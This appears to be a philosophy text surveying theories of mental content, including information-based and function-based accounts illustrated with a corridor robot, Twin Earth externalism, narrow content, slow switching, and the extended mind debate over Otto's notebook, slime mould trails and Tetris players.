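Vera and Simon assume that a symbol for a cat can appear in memory when no cat is there. This is impossible if the symbol carries the information that a cat is there. If x carries p in state s, then p is true in every possible state where x has the value it has in s, including s itself.

This is a serious gap in the theory if it is meant to explain belief. In the first section, an electrical fault flipped the robot's bit from 0 to 1 after a green lamp, and an onlooker said the robot had a false belief. If the modeller counts such faults as possible, a bit at 1 never carries "the lamp was red", even on runs without a fault. If the modeller excludes them, the theory does not cover the faulty run. The bit carries nothing false in either case.

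Rosenschein and Michal Irani developed a probabilistic version, in which a state carries the information that a condition holds if it makes the condition likely enough. For the peg that flips in 10% of runs, in a building where the two colours are equally common, the probability that the lamp was red when the peg is up is 0.9. If the threshold is 0.85, a raised peg carries the information that the lamp was red, and is wrong one time in ten.

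This allows for error, but designers can no longer combine parts so simply. If the robot also has an internal bit that is wrong in only 1% of runs, and that bit indicates green while the peg is up, the probability that the lamp was red falls from 0.9 to about 0.08. Rosenschein and Irani responded with what they called stable probabilities, where the designer states limits on how likely a condition is given only part of the machine's state.

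If probability determines the peg's content, that content also depends on how common red lamps are. If only one lamp in twenty is red, a raised peg makes red just 32% likely, although the peg and the robot are unchanged. Probability also cannot explain why a flipped peg counts as a mistake. When the peg is raised, the condition "the lamp was red or the peg flipped" has a probability of 1, so if that condition were the peg's content, the peg would never be wrong.

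### Content fixed by function

Philosophers including Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske proposed that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what evolution, learning or a designer selected it to do. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, so it can fail. Similarly, a raised peg can have the function of recording a red lamp even when wind raised it after a green one, in which case the record is false.

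Situated-automata theory contains a similar idea. The designer gives each value m an intended meaning M(m), which may not match the information the value carries when the machine is running. The induction proof guarantees a match only if the designer's assumptions are true. If one of them is false, the intended meaning can be false too.

Suppose a company designs the robot for the first building and then moves it to the third. The reading x = 1 now carries the information that right is correct, since an observer who knew the wiring could work that out from the peg. But the reading's function is still to send the robot left when left is correct, so on the function-based account it falsely represents that left is correct. Only this account explains why the robot's turn is a mistake, because it concerns what the reading is for rather than what an observer could learn from it. If reward later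 teaches the robot to turn right when the peg is up, the function of the reading will change too.

A state's function does not always determine a single content. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets and swim along the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this takes them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that harms them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim up towards it. If the magnet's function is to indicate where the oxygen-poor water is, it is now wrong. If its function is to indicate the direction of the field, it is working correctly and the bacteria are unlucky. The corridor robot's state could likewise mean "the lamp was red" or "left is correct". A designer can settle this by stating the intended meaning, but if the robot learned from reward, no one specified a meaning. The robot was rewarded for correct turns, which favours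 "left is correct", but it made those turns by recording the lamp's colour.

The account also makes content depend on the past. An accidentally assembled robot identical to the designed one would run the first building's corridor without a mistake. But since nothing selected its states for anything, they would have no functions and therefore no content, at least until it began to learn. Its peg reading would still carry the information that the lamp was red. Some philosophers accept this result, while others see it as a reason to reject the theory. The Twin Earth thought experiment raises a related question about people who are alike inside but live in different surroundings.

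## Same inner state, different belief

The philosopher Hilary Putnam invented Twin Earth, an imaginary planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and rain looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it isn't H₂O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. The people there speak English and call the liquid "water". In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) set the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth, and his exact duplicate, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. Putnam argued that they mean different things by "water".

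### Two arguments for content externalism

Putnam set out two traditional assumptions in *Meaning and Reference* (1973). One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines what the word applies to. The two Oscars are in the same psychological state but their words apply to different liquids, so the assumptions cannot both be true. Putnam gave up the first and concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

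His conclusion was about words. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended it to beliefs, and the extended argument runs as follows.

1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are alike in every internal respect.
2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and not to XYZ, while Twin Oscar's applies to XYZ and not to H₂O.
3. If a person's word applies to a certain liquid, the beliefs he expresses with that word are about that liquid.
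4. So Oscar's beliefs are about H₂O, and Twin Oscar's are about XYZ.
5. So two agents can be alike inside and have beliefs with different contents.

The argument depends on its second premise. Putnam defended it by considering how people explain the word "water". Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", meaning that the word applies to anything that is the same liquid as the stuff people usually call water. Finding out whether something is the same liquid may take a lot of science. An English speaker in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have been wrong, although nobody could have shown it. A critic can reply that in 1750 the word covered any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes. Putnam later allowed some leeway in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, where he said he would translate the Twin Earth word simply as "water" and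 might add a footnote about XYZ, depending on his purpose. He still thought a dictionary should record a difference in meaning.

The first premise is false as stated, because human bodies are mostly water. Putnam's example of elms and beeches avoids this problem. He said he could not tell the two trees apart. On a Twin Earth where people have switched the two words, his duplicate says "elm" and means beech. Neither man's body contains elm or beech, so the two can still be identical inside.

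Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, varied the community instead of the natural surroundings. A man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so the man gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagined the same man in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints.

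1. In the actual community, the man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. In the imagined community, his body, experiences and behaviour have exactly the same history up to the moment he speaks to the doctor.
3. In that community, neither "arthritis" nor any other word he knows means arthritis, so he has no beliefs about arthritis.
4. So the contents of his beliefs differ between the two cases, although everything inside him is the same.

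The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that the man has a belief about arthritis even though he misunderstands what arthritis is. Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal deny that he has such a belief. On their view, he has the same broader concept in both communities and wrongly connects it with the English word "arthritis". But the man reacts as if the doctor has corrected him about his illness, and doesn't reply that he was using the word in his own sense. The objection might also apply to most people, since most have some mistaken idea about most diseases, and it would be odd if they had no beliefs about any of them. Burge's case may still prove less than people often claim. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, denies that it shows that every ascription of a belief depends on the believer's social surroundings.

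Both arguments allow beliefs to be in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this with Donald Davidson's comparison to sunburn. A patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sunburn is on the skin. Likewise, a belief can be in the head even if what it is about depends on a lake. Whether a sentence in a notebook can be a belief is a separate question.

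### Wanting water

The same reasoning applies to desires. In *Other Bodies* (1982), Burge imagines a man, Adam, who hopes there is some water within twenty miles. His duplicate on Twin Earth says the same words to himself, but hopes for XYZ. Different conditions would satisfy the two hopes. If the only liquid within twenty miles of Adam were XYZ, his hope would not be fulfilled, even if he drank the XYZ and never found out it wasn't water.

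A person can therefore feel satisfied even though their desire has not been satisfied. Adam might feel content after drinking XYZ, just as someone who wanted an original painting might be happy for life with a forgery.

The two men also share some desires. If each just wants something to drink, either liquid would satisfy him. The Twin Earth argument applies only to desires for a particular kind of thing, and an observer may find it hard to tell which sort of desire an agent has.

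### Identical movements, different contents

Oscar and Twin Oscar each walk to a well, lower a bucket and drink. Their muscles move the same way because their brains are in the same state. If one wants H₂O and the other wants XYZ, that difference seems to play no part in producing the movements.

In 1987 Jerry Fodor developed this worry into an argument from causal powers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* sets out in three premises. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour because of their content. A thing's causal powers, its capacities to produce effects, depend only on what it is like internally. But people who are alike internally can have beliefs and desires with different ordinary contents. So the content that causes behaviour must be of another kind, which the twins share.

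Two reasons support the second premise. First, surroundings can change what a person does only by first changing something inside the person. Second, we compare people's powers in the same setting. Lifting 100 kilograms on the Moon does not make an astronaut stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. Likewise, Oscar gets H₂O from his tap and Twin Oscar gets XYZ from his, but in the same kitchen they would get the same liquid.

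Burge replied that we often identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. A heart and a similar organ that serves to pump waste are different kinds of organ, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. Fodor accepted in 1991 that some relations to the outside affect causal powers, such as being a planet, while others do not, such as belonging to a universe where a certain coin landed heads. To separate these, he proposed roughly that a relational property is causally irrelevant to any outcome it is logically connected to. A desire for water leads to attempts to get water, but that may follow merely from how we describe the desire and the attempt. Fodor concluded that ordinary content fails the test. But by 1995 he no longer thought that narrow content was important for psychology.

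Another reply is that we want to explain what agents achieve as well as how their bodies move. The corridor robot turned left at a raised peg both in the first building and in the third, where an electrician had reversed the lamps. Its circuit explains both turns, but not why the robot reached the correct arm in the first building and the wrong arm in the third. Similarly, Oscar's brain state explains why his arm goes down into the well. To explain why he comes home with water, and why he would have gone to the river if the well had been dry, we say that he wanted water and knew where to find it. Timothy Williamson defends ordinary content on similar grounds. He argues that actions that take time usually involve complicated interactions with the environment, and that contents that depend on the environment help us understand those actions.

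This reply works for achievements, but it does not refute Fodor. An internalist, who holds that some content depends only on what is inside the agent, can describe Oscar's inner state and his surroundings separately and predict the same trip to the river. Ordinary content conveniently combines the two descriptions, but the twins may still share something that explains their movements.

Dretske gave ordinary content a role in explaining the movements too. In his account, behaviour is a process in which an inner state causes a movement, and content explains how that state came to cause that movement. Suppose the corridor robot learned its turns from reward. A raised peg now makes it turn left because, during learning, the peg was raised when the lamp was red, and turning left was then rewarded. Likewise, Oscar's inner state leads him to wells because of his past dealings with H₂O, while Twin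 Oscar has the same wiring because of his dealings with XYZ.

### Content that twins share

If ordinary content differs between twins, those who think the twins also share a kind of content have to explain what that kind is. It is called narrow content, and Fodor's argument is not the only reason to look for it. Saul Kripke described Pierre, who grows up in France believing what he expresses as "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to London, doesn't realise that it is the city he has heard about, and comes to believe that London is not pretty. His two beliefs contradict each other, yet he has made no mistake in reasoning. If the beliefs have different narrow contents, that would explain how a rational person could hold both.

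One proposal is that narrow content is a description, such as "the clear, colourless liquid that falls from the sky around here". But the meanings of "liquid" and "sky" may themselves depend on the surroundings. Another proposal identifies narrow content with a state's role in reasoning, meaning the beliefs that lead to it and those it leads to. Twins share these roles, but a role in reasoning does not by itself determine when a belief is true, so it is doubtful whether it counts as content.

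Stephen White and Fodor treated narrow content as a function from surroundings to ordinary content. Let c be a context, which includes both where a thinker is now and where he acquired his concepts. The narrow content f of the belief that Oscar expresses as "water is wet" then gives

f(Earth) = H₂O is wet, and f(Twin Earth) = XYZ is wet

Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same narrow content, f. Nobody can state it in English, because English words have ordinary contents. It also has no truth conditions of its own. If Lake Superior were full of XYZ, Twin Oscar's belief that it was full of "water" would be true and Oscar's would be false, although the two beliefs share the same narrow content.

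A refinement recovers truth conditions. Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks "that beaker contains water". Each row of the table is a situation in which he might have this thought, and the entries show whether the thought he has in that situation is true of each liquid.

| Situation of the thinker | XYZ in the beaker | H₂O in the beaker | Sulphuric acid in the beaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakes of XYZ, beaker of XYZ | true | false | false |
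| Lakes of H₂O, beaker of H₂O | false | true | false |
| Lakes of H₂O, beaker of acid | false | true | false |

Each row gives an ordinary content. The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the truth of the thought in the situation where Oscar has it: true, true, false. In symbols,

D(c) = the truth value of f(c) in c itself

Oscar doesn't know which row he is in, but he knows that his thought is true if the beaker holds the stuff he learned to call water. D captures this knowledge, which his twin shares.

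Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker asked what has to stay the same from row to row. If it is only the physical pattern in Oscar's brain, the table must include worlds where that pattern means that dogs have fur. If it is the ordinary content, the table leaves out Twin Earth. If it is the narrow content, we must know that content before we can draw the table. David Chalmers avoids the table by asking what a thinker should conclude if he accepted that the world was a certain way. If Oscar learned that all the lakes around him had always held XYZ, he would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water.

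### Mirror Man

In their 2018 book *Narrow Content*, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued that no interesting kind of content is narrow, a case they summarise in *Précis of narrow content* (2020). They call a content narrow only if any two thoughts must share it when they are qualitatively alike, both in themselves and in their relations to the thinker's whole inner life. The content must also determine whether a thought is true, given certain facts about where the thought occurs.

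They then show that the world, the thinker and the time together don't settle whether a thought with a given narrow content is true. A defender of narrow content has to specify the thinker as well as the world, because duplicates in one world can have matching thoughts of which one is true and one is false. The defender also has to specify the time, because Loop Lady's inner life repeats endlessly, and the same thought may be true in one round and false in another. Mirror Man is perfectly symmetrical. He sees what look like two people, one on each side, and thinks of each "that is human". The figure on his left is human and the one on his right is wax, so only one of the thoughts is true, even though they are qualitatively alike and belong to one person at one time.

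The defender could add the thought itself to the list of facts. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that this makes the task too easy, because the defender could then assign the same content to every thought anyone ever has and attribute all differences in truth to differences between the thoughts.

Chalmers, in a review also titled *Narrow Content*, accepts that Mirror Man refutes narrow content so defined, but denies that this shows that content depends on the environment. He argues that the same reasoning, applied to a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy, would wrongly prove that content depends on something outside the galaxy. On his view, Mirror Man's two thoughts differ because they involve different experiences, both of which are inside him. Each thought is about whatever causes the experience it involves. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content"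 Narrow Content?*, answer the charge of triviality by arguing that internalists are interested only in contents that a thinker actually represents. An arbitrary assignment of contents to thoughts need not capture what the thinker represents.

Chalmers's answer saves internalism, but even the internal contents it describes are not strictly the same in both twins. Oscar's thought is about the cause of Oscar's experience, and Twin Oscar's is about the cause of Twin Oscar's. Chalmers acknowledges that these contents are not narrow in the official sense. But Fodor wanted a content that twins share, to explain why they move alike. An internalist who accepts Chalmers's answer has to say instead that the two contents have the same form, and that the form explains the movements.

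### Beliefs about oneself and the present

Mirror Man's thoughts contain the word "that", which picks out different things on different occasions. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne fail to separate such thoughts from others, and that many of their arguments are therefore irrelevant to whether content is narrow. "I" and "now" work similarly. If Oscar and his duplicate both think "I am hungry", one thought is about Oscar and the other is about his duplicate. This difference doesn't depend on chemistry or on how experts use words.

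John Perry showed in 1979 how much these thoughts matter for action. He described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper. The trail accurately recorded his own path, but he had taken it for someone else's. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and adjusted his own sack only when he believed "I am making a mess". In Perry's similar example about time, a professor who knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he realises that it starts now.

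Perry distinguished what someone believes from the way he believes it. Two shoppers who think "I am making a mess" believe different things, since each belief is about a different person, but they believe them in the same way. This shared way of believing explains why both reach for their sacks.

David Lewis put the common element into the content itself. He imagined two gods who know every fact about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. What they lack is knowledge of their own place in the world, so a set of possible worlds cannot represent it. Lewis used centred worlds instead, each made up of a world w, a person i and a time t. The content of "I am hungry" is then

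{(w, i, t) : i is hungry at t in w}

For Lewis, everyone who thinks "I am hungry" has a belief with the same content, and whether it is true depends on who has it and when. Perry instead counts the thinker and the time as part of the content, so different thinkers believe different things. On both accounts, an inner state alone does not determine whether such a belief is true.

Marks raise the same problem. A robot may turn the wrong way if yesterday's peg is still standing and the robot takes it to mean "the lamp was red on this journey". The peg is still a correct record of the journey on which the robot raised it.

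In *Other Bodies*, Burge rejected Putnam's view that words like "water" are indexical, which would make "water" short for "the liquid around here". "Here" applies to a new place as soon as the speaker moves. But if a spaceship took Oscar to Twin Earth for an afternoon, his word "water" would still apply to H₂O, and he would be wrong to call the contents of a Twin Earth glass "water".

### An unnoticed move

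A longer stay might change what Oscar's thoughts are about. Suppose someone moves him to Twin Earth while he sleeps, and he lives there for years without noticing. At first his "water" thoughts are still about H₂O. But he now drinks XYZ, washes in it and talks about it with people who have never encountered H₂O, so it seems his "water" thoughts will gradually come to be about XYZ. Burge introduced this kind of case, known as slow switching, in 1988. Oscar cannot detect the change by looking inward, because his thoughts seem the same to him as before.

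Burge held that Oscar still knows what he is thinking. When Oscar thinks "I am thinking about water", that thought takes its content from his thought about water, so both are about H₂O or both are about XYZ. He can know what he is thinking without being able to tell whether it is the same as what he thought ten years ago.

In 1989 Paul Boghossian used memory to raise a difficulty for this reply. Suppose Oscar learns that someone has moved him at some point, but not when. He can't tell whether he was thinking about H₂O or XYZ on a certain Monday long ago. Yet he seems to have forgotten nothing, and if so, Boghossian reasoned, he didn't know then either. Sorgiovanni (2015) also finds a tension between Burge's account of content and ordinary ideas about self-knowledge, and traces it to slow switching.

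Peter Ludlow replied in 1995 that a person can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. If surroundings fix what Oscar's present thoughts are about, they may also fix what his memories are about. On that view, his memory of Monday's thought is now about XYZ. He may well have known on Monday what he was thinking and since lost that knowledge, with no lapse of memory.

Ludlow's reply has a strange consequence for beliefs about the past. Oscar remembers that the lake near his childhood home was full of water. While he lived on Earth, this belief was true. If its content shifts along with that of his other beliefs, he now believes, falsely, that the lake was full of XYZ. A false belief has replaced a true one, even though neither the lake nor the trace in his brain has changed.

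Alternatively, the memory might keep its old content. Oscar's belief about the lake then stays true, but he can make a mistake in reasoning that he has no way of noticing. He remembers that the lake held water, sees that his glass holds water, and concludes that the lake and the glass held the same liquid. The argument fails because "water" stands for H₂O in the first step and XYZ in the second. Boghossian used cases like this to argue that, if externalism is true, thinkers cannot check their own logic by reflection alone.

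Whether a move changes what Oscar's memory is about may depend on the kind of memory. A memory of a particular lake goes back to one encounter with H₂O, and it is hard to see why drinking XYZ later would change what it is about. But Oscar keeps using and testing a general belief, such as that water boils when heated. After some years nearly all the tests will have involved XYZ, so the belief may come to be about XYZ. In either case, keeping the same inner state is not enough to keep the same belief. The state also needs the right connection to what it was originally about, and a move can weaken that connection without leaving any sign inside the agent.

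Oscar would misread even his own written records. Suppose he brought a diary with the entry "the lake had good water". The words have not changed, but after years on Twin Earth he will take the entry to be about the liquid he drinks there. Adding "on Earth" would not have helped, because his new neighbours also call their planet "Earth".

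## Whether an outside store is part of the agent's mind

Oscar had to interpret his diary before he could use it, and he got it wrong. But some people consult their own notes so often and so readily that the notes seem to work like memories. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that such a note can be one of its owner's beliefs, even though it is outside the owner's body. This extended mind thesis concerns where a belief is, while content externalism concerns what a belief is about, and neither view implies the other.

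### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook, and also walks to 53rd Street.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Most beliefs are like this, and philosophers call them dispositional. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto had the same dispositional belief before he opened his notebook:

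1. Stored information is a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what a person does.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory plays for her.
3. The entry is outside Otto's skin, but location alone makes no difference.
4. So the entry is one of Otto's beliefs.

The third step relies on what later writers call the parity principle. The principle is that if part of the world does something we would count as thinking had it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers support this with three ways of judging whether a shape on a screen fits a socket. One person turns the shape in her imagination. Another presses a button that turns it on the screen. A third, in the future, has a brain implant that turns it as fast as the button does. Using the implant seems to be thinking as much as using imagination is, and the button does the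 same job as the implant.

A critic could say that Otto believes only that the museum is at the address in his notebook, and learns the address by reading the notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to explaining almost everything Otto does. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believed the museum was wherever her memory placed it.

The thesis doesn't turn every handy source of information into a belief. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

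- **Availability:** when the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Access:** he can get the information without difficulty.
- **Trust:** he accepts what he reads automatically.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information earlier, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, because people may acquire some ordinary beliefs without noticing. The other features come in degrees. A guidebook that someone consults once is unlikely to qualify, but a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of that customer's beliefs. Otto keeps his beliefs when he showers without his notebook, just as Inga keeps hers when she falls asleep. They also leave open whether experiences depend only on what is inside the person.

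### Active and passive surroundings

Clark and Chalmers call their view active externalism and contrast it with the passive externalism of Putnam and Burge. On Twin Earth, the twins' beliefs have different contents because their histories differ, but the twins move in the same way. Twin Otto is like Otto from the skin inwards, but some time ago he wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street while Otto walks to 53rd. Here the external difference changes what they do, so Fodor's worry about causal powers doesn't arise.

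The peg is an active part of the corridor robot's surroundings, because moving it changes the robot's turn. The wiring of the lamps is passive in Clark and Chalmers's sense, because reversing it changes what a raised peg indicates but not how the robot responds to the peg.

However, Twin Otto's case does not show that the belief is in the notebook. Both men read their notebooks before they set off, and reading them makes their internal states differ. Someone who thinks that all beliefs are in the head can say that each man acquired his belief about the street by reading. Both sides agree that two agents with the same internal state can act differently when they observe different things. The case for extended belief therefore rests on the parity argument.

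### Slime mould and its trail

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single cell with many nuclei and no nervous system. It leaves a trail of non-living slime as it crawls. According to Aeon's *What can slime mould teach us about biological memory*, slime trails in the wild are most common where a mould has already foraged, so a trail could indicate that little food is left.

Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, first tested whether the mould avoids slime. They put each mould at the base of a Y-shaped agar track with identical food at the end of each arm. When one arm was coated with slime, 39 of 40 moulds took the clean arm. When both arms were coated, the moulds crossed the slime and showed no preference between the arms. The researchers concluded that the mould chooses to avoid slime, and stops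 avoiding it when there is no clean alternative. But a simple repellent would produce the same result, because the mould would have no reason to prefer either of two equally repellent arms.

Their main experiment used a trap that roboticists use to test navigation. A U-shaped sheet of acetate lay between the mould and a well of sugar solution, with its open side facing the mould. The sugar spread through the jelly under the acetate and drew the mould into the U, but the mould could not cross the dry acetate. To escape, it had to stop following the sugar and go around. On clean jelly, the mould's own trail marked where it had already been. In half the dishes, the researchers used jelly that other moulds had already covered with slime, so a new trail did not stand out.

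Within 120 hours, 23 of 24 moulds reached the sugar on clean jelly, but only 8 of 24 did on coated jelly, where they spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already visited. To check whether the coating slowed the moulds down or hid the sugar from them, the researchers repeated the test without the trap. All but one of the moulds in each group reached the sugar, and the coating made no significant difference to their speed or the time they took. The coating therefore hindered the moulds only when they needed to detect where they had been.

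Coating the dish is like raising every peg in a building before the robot arrives. The marks are still there, but they no longer distinguish one past from another. The trail also shows only that a mould has been somewhere, not when or which mould it was. On the Y-shaped track, the moulds avoided slime they had not produced. Sims has suggested that the memory belongs to whichever mould encounters and uses the slime. In a clean dish with one mould, the trail reliably records that mould's past, but it would not if several moulds shared the dish.

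In another study, *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions*, Reid, Beekman and colleagues found that the mould also avoids patches it has already exploited. Reid and colleagues suggest that chemicals deposited in the environment were the first step towards internal memory in animals. The trap experiment shows that an organism can use a trail without a brain, but it doesn't show which kind of memory evolved first.

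### People who look again

Humans have internal memories but often use their surroundings instead. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio studied players of Tetris, who have to fit falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers report from Kirsh and Maglio's 1994 paper that rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Rotating it mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds.

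Kirsh and Maglio found that Tetris players often turned a shape to find out whether it would fit, not just to position it for a gap they had already chosen. They called this an epistemic action, which changes the world to make a mental task easier. People take a pragmatic action, such as plugging a hole in a dam, because they want the physical result itself. The timings support the earlier explanation that players turn shapes on the screen because imagining the rotation is slow.

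Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and Jeff Pelz reported a similar result for memory in 1995. They tracked people's eye movements as they copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. People usually looked at the pattern, picked up a block of the right colour, looked at the pattern again, and then put the block in place. They could have remembered both the colour and the position from the first look. When looking back at the pattern meant turning their heads, people did it less often and relied more on memory.

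A simple comparison of costs explains this change. Let c be the cost of looking again, m the cost of remembering, e the probability that the memory is wrong, and k the cost of a mistake. Looking again is better if

c < m + e · k

Moving the pattern further away raises c, so remembering becomes the better choice more often. The comparison treats the head and the screen as two places to get the same information, much as the parity principle does. But it does not show that the screen is part of the mind, because an agent can compare two sources of information even when one of them is outside its mind.

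### Connected to a mind or part of one

Adams and Aizawa begin *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They answer on Clark's behalf that it was connected to a mathematician. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one, which they call the "coupling-constitution fallacy". Nerve cells, for example, interact closely with the muscles they control but are not part of them.

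Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for extended minds commits this fallacy, and they appear to be right. The argument above depends on Otto's connection to his notebook, but it also requires that the entry play the role of a belief. Adams and Aizawa say that Clark would have to count a rock as part of someone's memory if the person always carried it, used it often and trusted it. But an ordinary rock contains no address to look up, so it can't do what Otto's entry does. Adams and Maher still think that a close connection is not enough, and that the system must also engage in meaningful activity for which it takes responsibility as a whole.

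Adams and Aizawa also propose a test for whether a process is cognitive. The process must involve some content that does not come from social convention, and it must be the right kind of causal process. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they accept that extended minds are possible but argue that nobody has shown that any exist.

The requirement about content seems to count against Otto's notebook, because the words in it have their meaning by convention. Clark answers with the example of someone who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles that represent sets. The meaning of the overlap is conventional, but the person is clearly thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that circles on paper and a mental image of circles can get their meanings in different ways. They say the image depends on the convention only historically, in the way that a mental image of a car depends on cars having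 existed.

That is a good reply to Clark's example, but it does not exclude the notebook. Adams and Aizawa say that a cognitive process must involve some non-conventional content, not that every part of it must have such content. A process that includes both Otto's brain and his notebook meets this requirement. A process that includes a slime trail might meet it too. No convention gives the trail a meaning, so if it means "already visited", that meaning must come from something else, perhaps the trail's function.

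The requirement about causal processes is more serious. Adams and Aizawa argue that brains process information differently from tools, which is why a brain can recognise faces in varied conditions and a DVD player cannot. Tools also differ so much from one another that a single science of brains and tools seems unlikely. Clark replies that there may be general laws of storing, transforming and retrieving information that apply to both Otto and Inga. Adams and Aizawa answer that he has not produced any such law.

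At least one law applies both in the head and on paper, since a task requires the same minimum number of bits in either. But this law also applies to a DVD player, so it can't show that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Clark (2006) replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that Adams and Aizawa's own account counts against extended minds only if they add implausible claims to it. The dispute therefore depends on how similar two processes have to be before a science of the mind should group them together.

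### Using a tool without absorbing it

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, grants that people depend on their surroundings far more than psychologists once assumed. His alternative is embedded cognition, the view that thinking takes place inside the organism but relies heavily on things outside it. Suppose a man wants to speak to his best friend, who is the only other living thing in the room. He can find her by looking for signs of life, without comparing everything he sees with a detailed mental picture of her. On the embedded view, the room makes his task easier but is not part of his mind.

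If both theories explain such cases equally well, Rupert thinks scientists should prefer embedded cognition because it requires less change to their existing ideas. He also warns that needing to study something to understand a process does not make it part of that process. A historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but the economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, a psychologist may need to study Otto's notebook to understand Otto, even if the notebook is not part of his mind.

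Rupert then raises a problem for the four conditions. Otto can phone directory enquiries whenever he needs a number, gets the answer easily and trusts the operator. The conditions of availability, access and trust would imply that he already believes the correct number for everyone in the directory, which is absurd. Requiring past endorsement avoids this result, since Otto has never considered most of those numbers. But then what belongs to Otto's mind depends on a conscious event inside him, although the thesis was supposed to give the inside no special status.

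The philosopher William Lycan suggested another solution, requiring that the person produced the marks. Rupert replies that someone can create an enormous database by pressing one key, without knowing anything in it. A defender could also call the directory a doubtful case and Otto's notebook a clear one, since Clark and Chalmers allow borderline cases. But that doesn't explain what makes the notebook different, and past endorsement still seems to be the best explanation.

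Rupert also argues that external stores lack many of the detailed properties of human memory. One of these is interference, in which learning something new makes similar things harder to recall. If a friend changes her phone number, Inga may mix up the old and new numbers, whereas writing the new number in Otto's notebook leaves the old one as legible as before. A theory that covered both kinds of store would have to leave out much of what psychologists have discovered about memory.

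One reply is that memory and notebook do not need to be alike. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a "second wave" of work on the extended mind, which held that outside stores complement the brain instead of working the same way. On this view, a notebook is valuable partly because it does what the brain does badly, such as keeping two similar numbers apart. But the original argument depended on the close similarity between Otto and Inga. Because this reply gives up that similarity, its defenders need another reason to call the notebook part of a mind instead of a very good tool.

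An experiment on Otto is unlikely to settle the matter. If someone hides his notebook, he will not find the museum. Clark and Chalmers can explain this by saying that he has lost some of his beliefs, and Rupert can explain it by saying that he has lost a tool. Clark and Chalmers prefer their description because it shortens explanations of Otto's behaviour, while Rupert prefers his because it leaves the rest of psychology as it is. The better description is the one that leads to more discoveries, and Rupert's has the advantage for now because it can use existing research on human memory without revising what "memory" means.

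### Criteria for memory

In *Is external memory memory?*, Michaelian (2012) argues only against counting external memory as a kind of memory, not against extended minds. He says that the claim that external memory is not memory is no more paradoxical than the claim that fool's gold is not gold.

He first tests the four conditions on ordinary human memory and finds that it meets only availability. At any given moment, people cannot recall much of what they have stored. This is useful, because they would be overwhelmed if every search brought back everything relevant. They also do not automatically trust what they recall, but judge its accuracy partly by how detailed it is and how easily it came to mind. And they store information they never accepted, such as a rumour they did not believe.

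| Store | Availability | Access | Trust | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Directory enquiries | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Inga's memory, on Michaelian's account | yes | only in part | after checking | not always |
| Slime trail | wherever the mould has been | on contact | yes, when there is a clean alternative | no |
| Corridor robot's peg | yes | at the junction | yes | no conscious acceptance |

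Michaelian then loosens the conditions so that only some of the information has to be accessible, the owner can decide whether to accept it, and the store keeps information because it is relevant. Otto's notebook meets these conditions too. Martin and colleagues also used relevance as a test.

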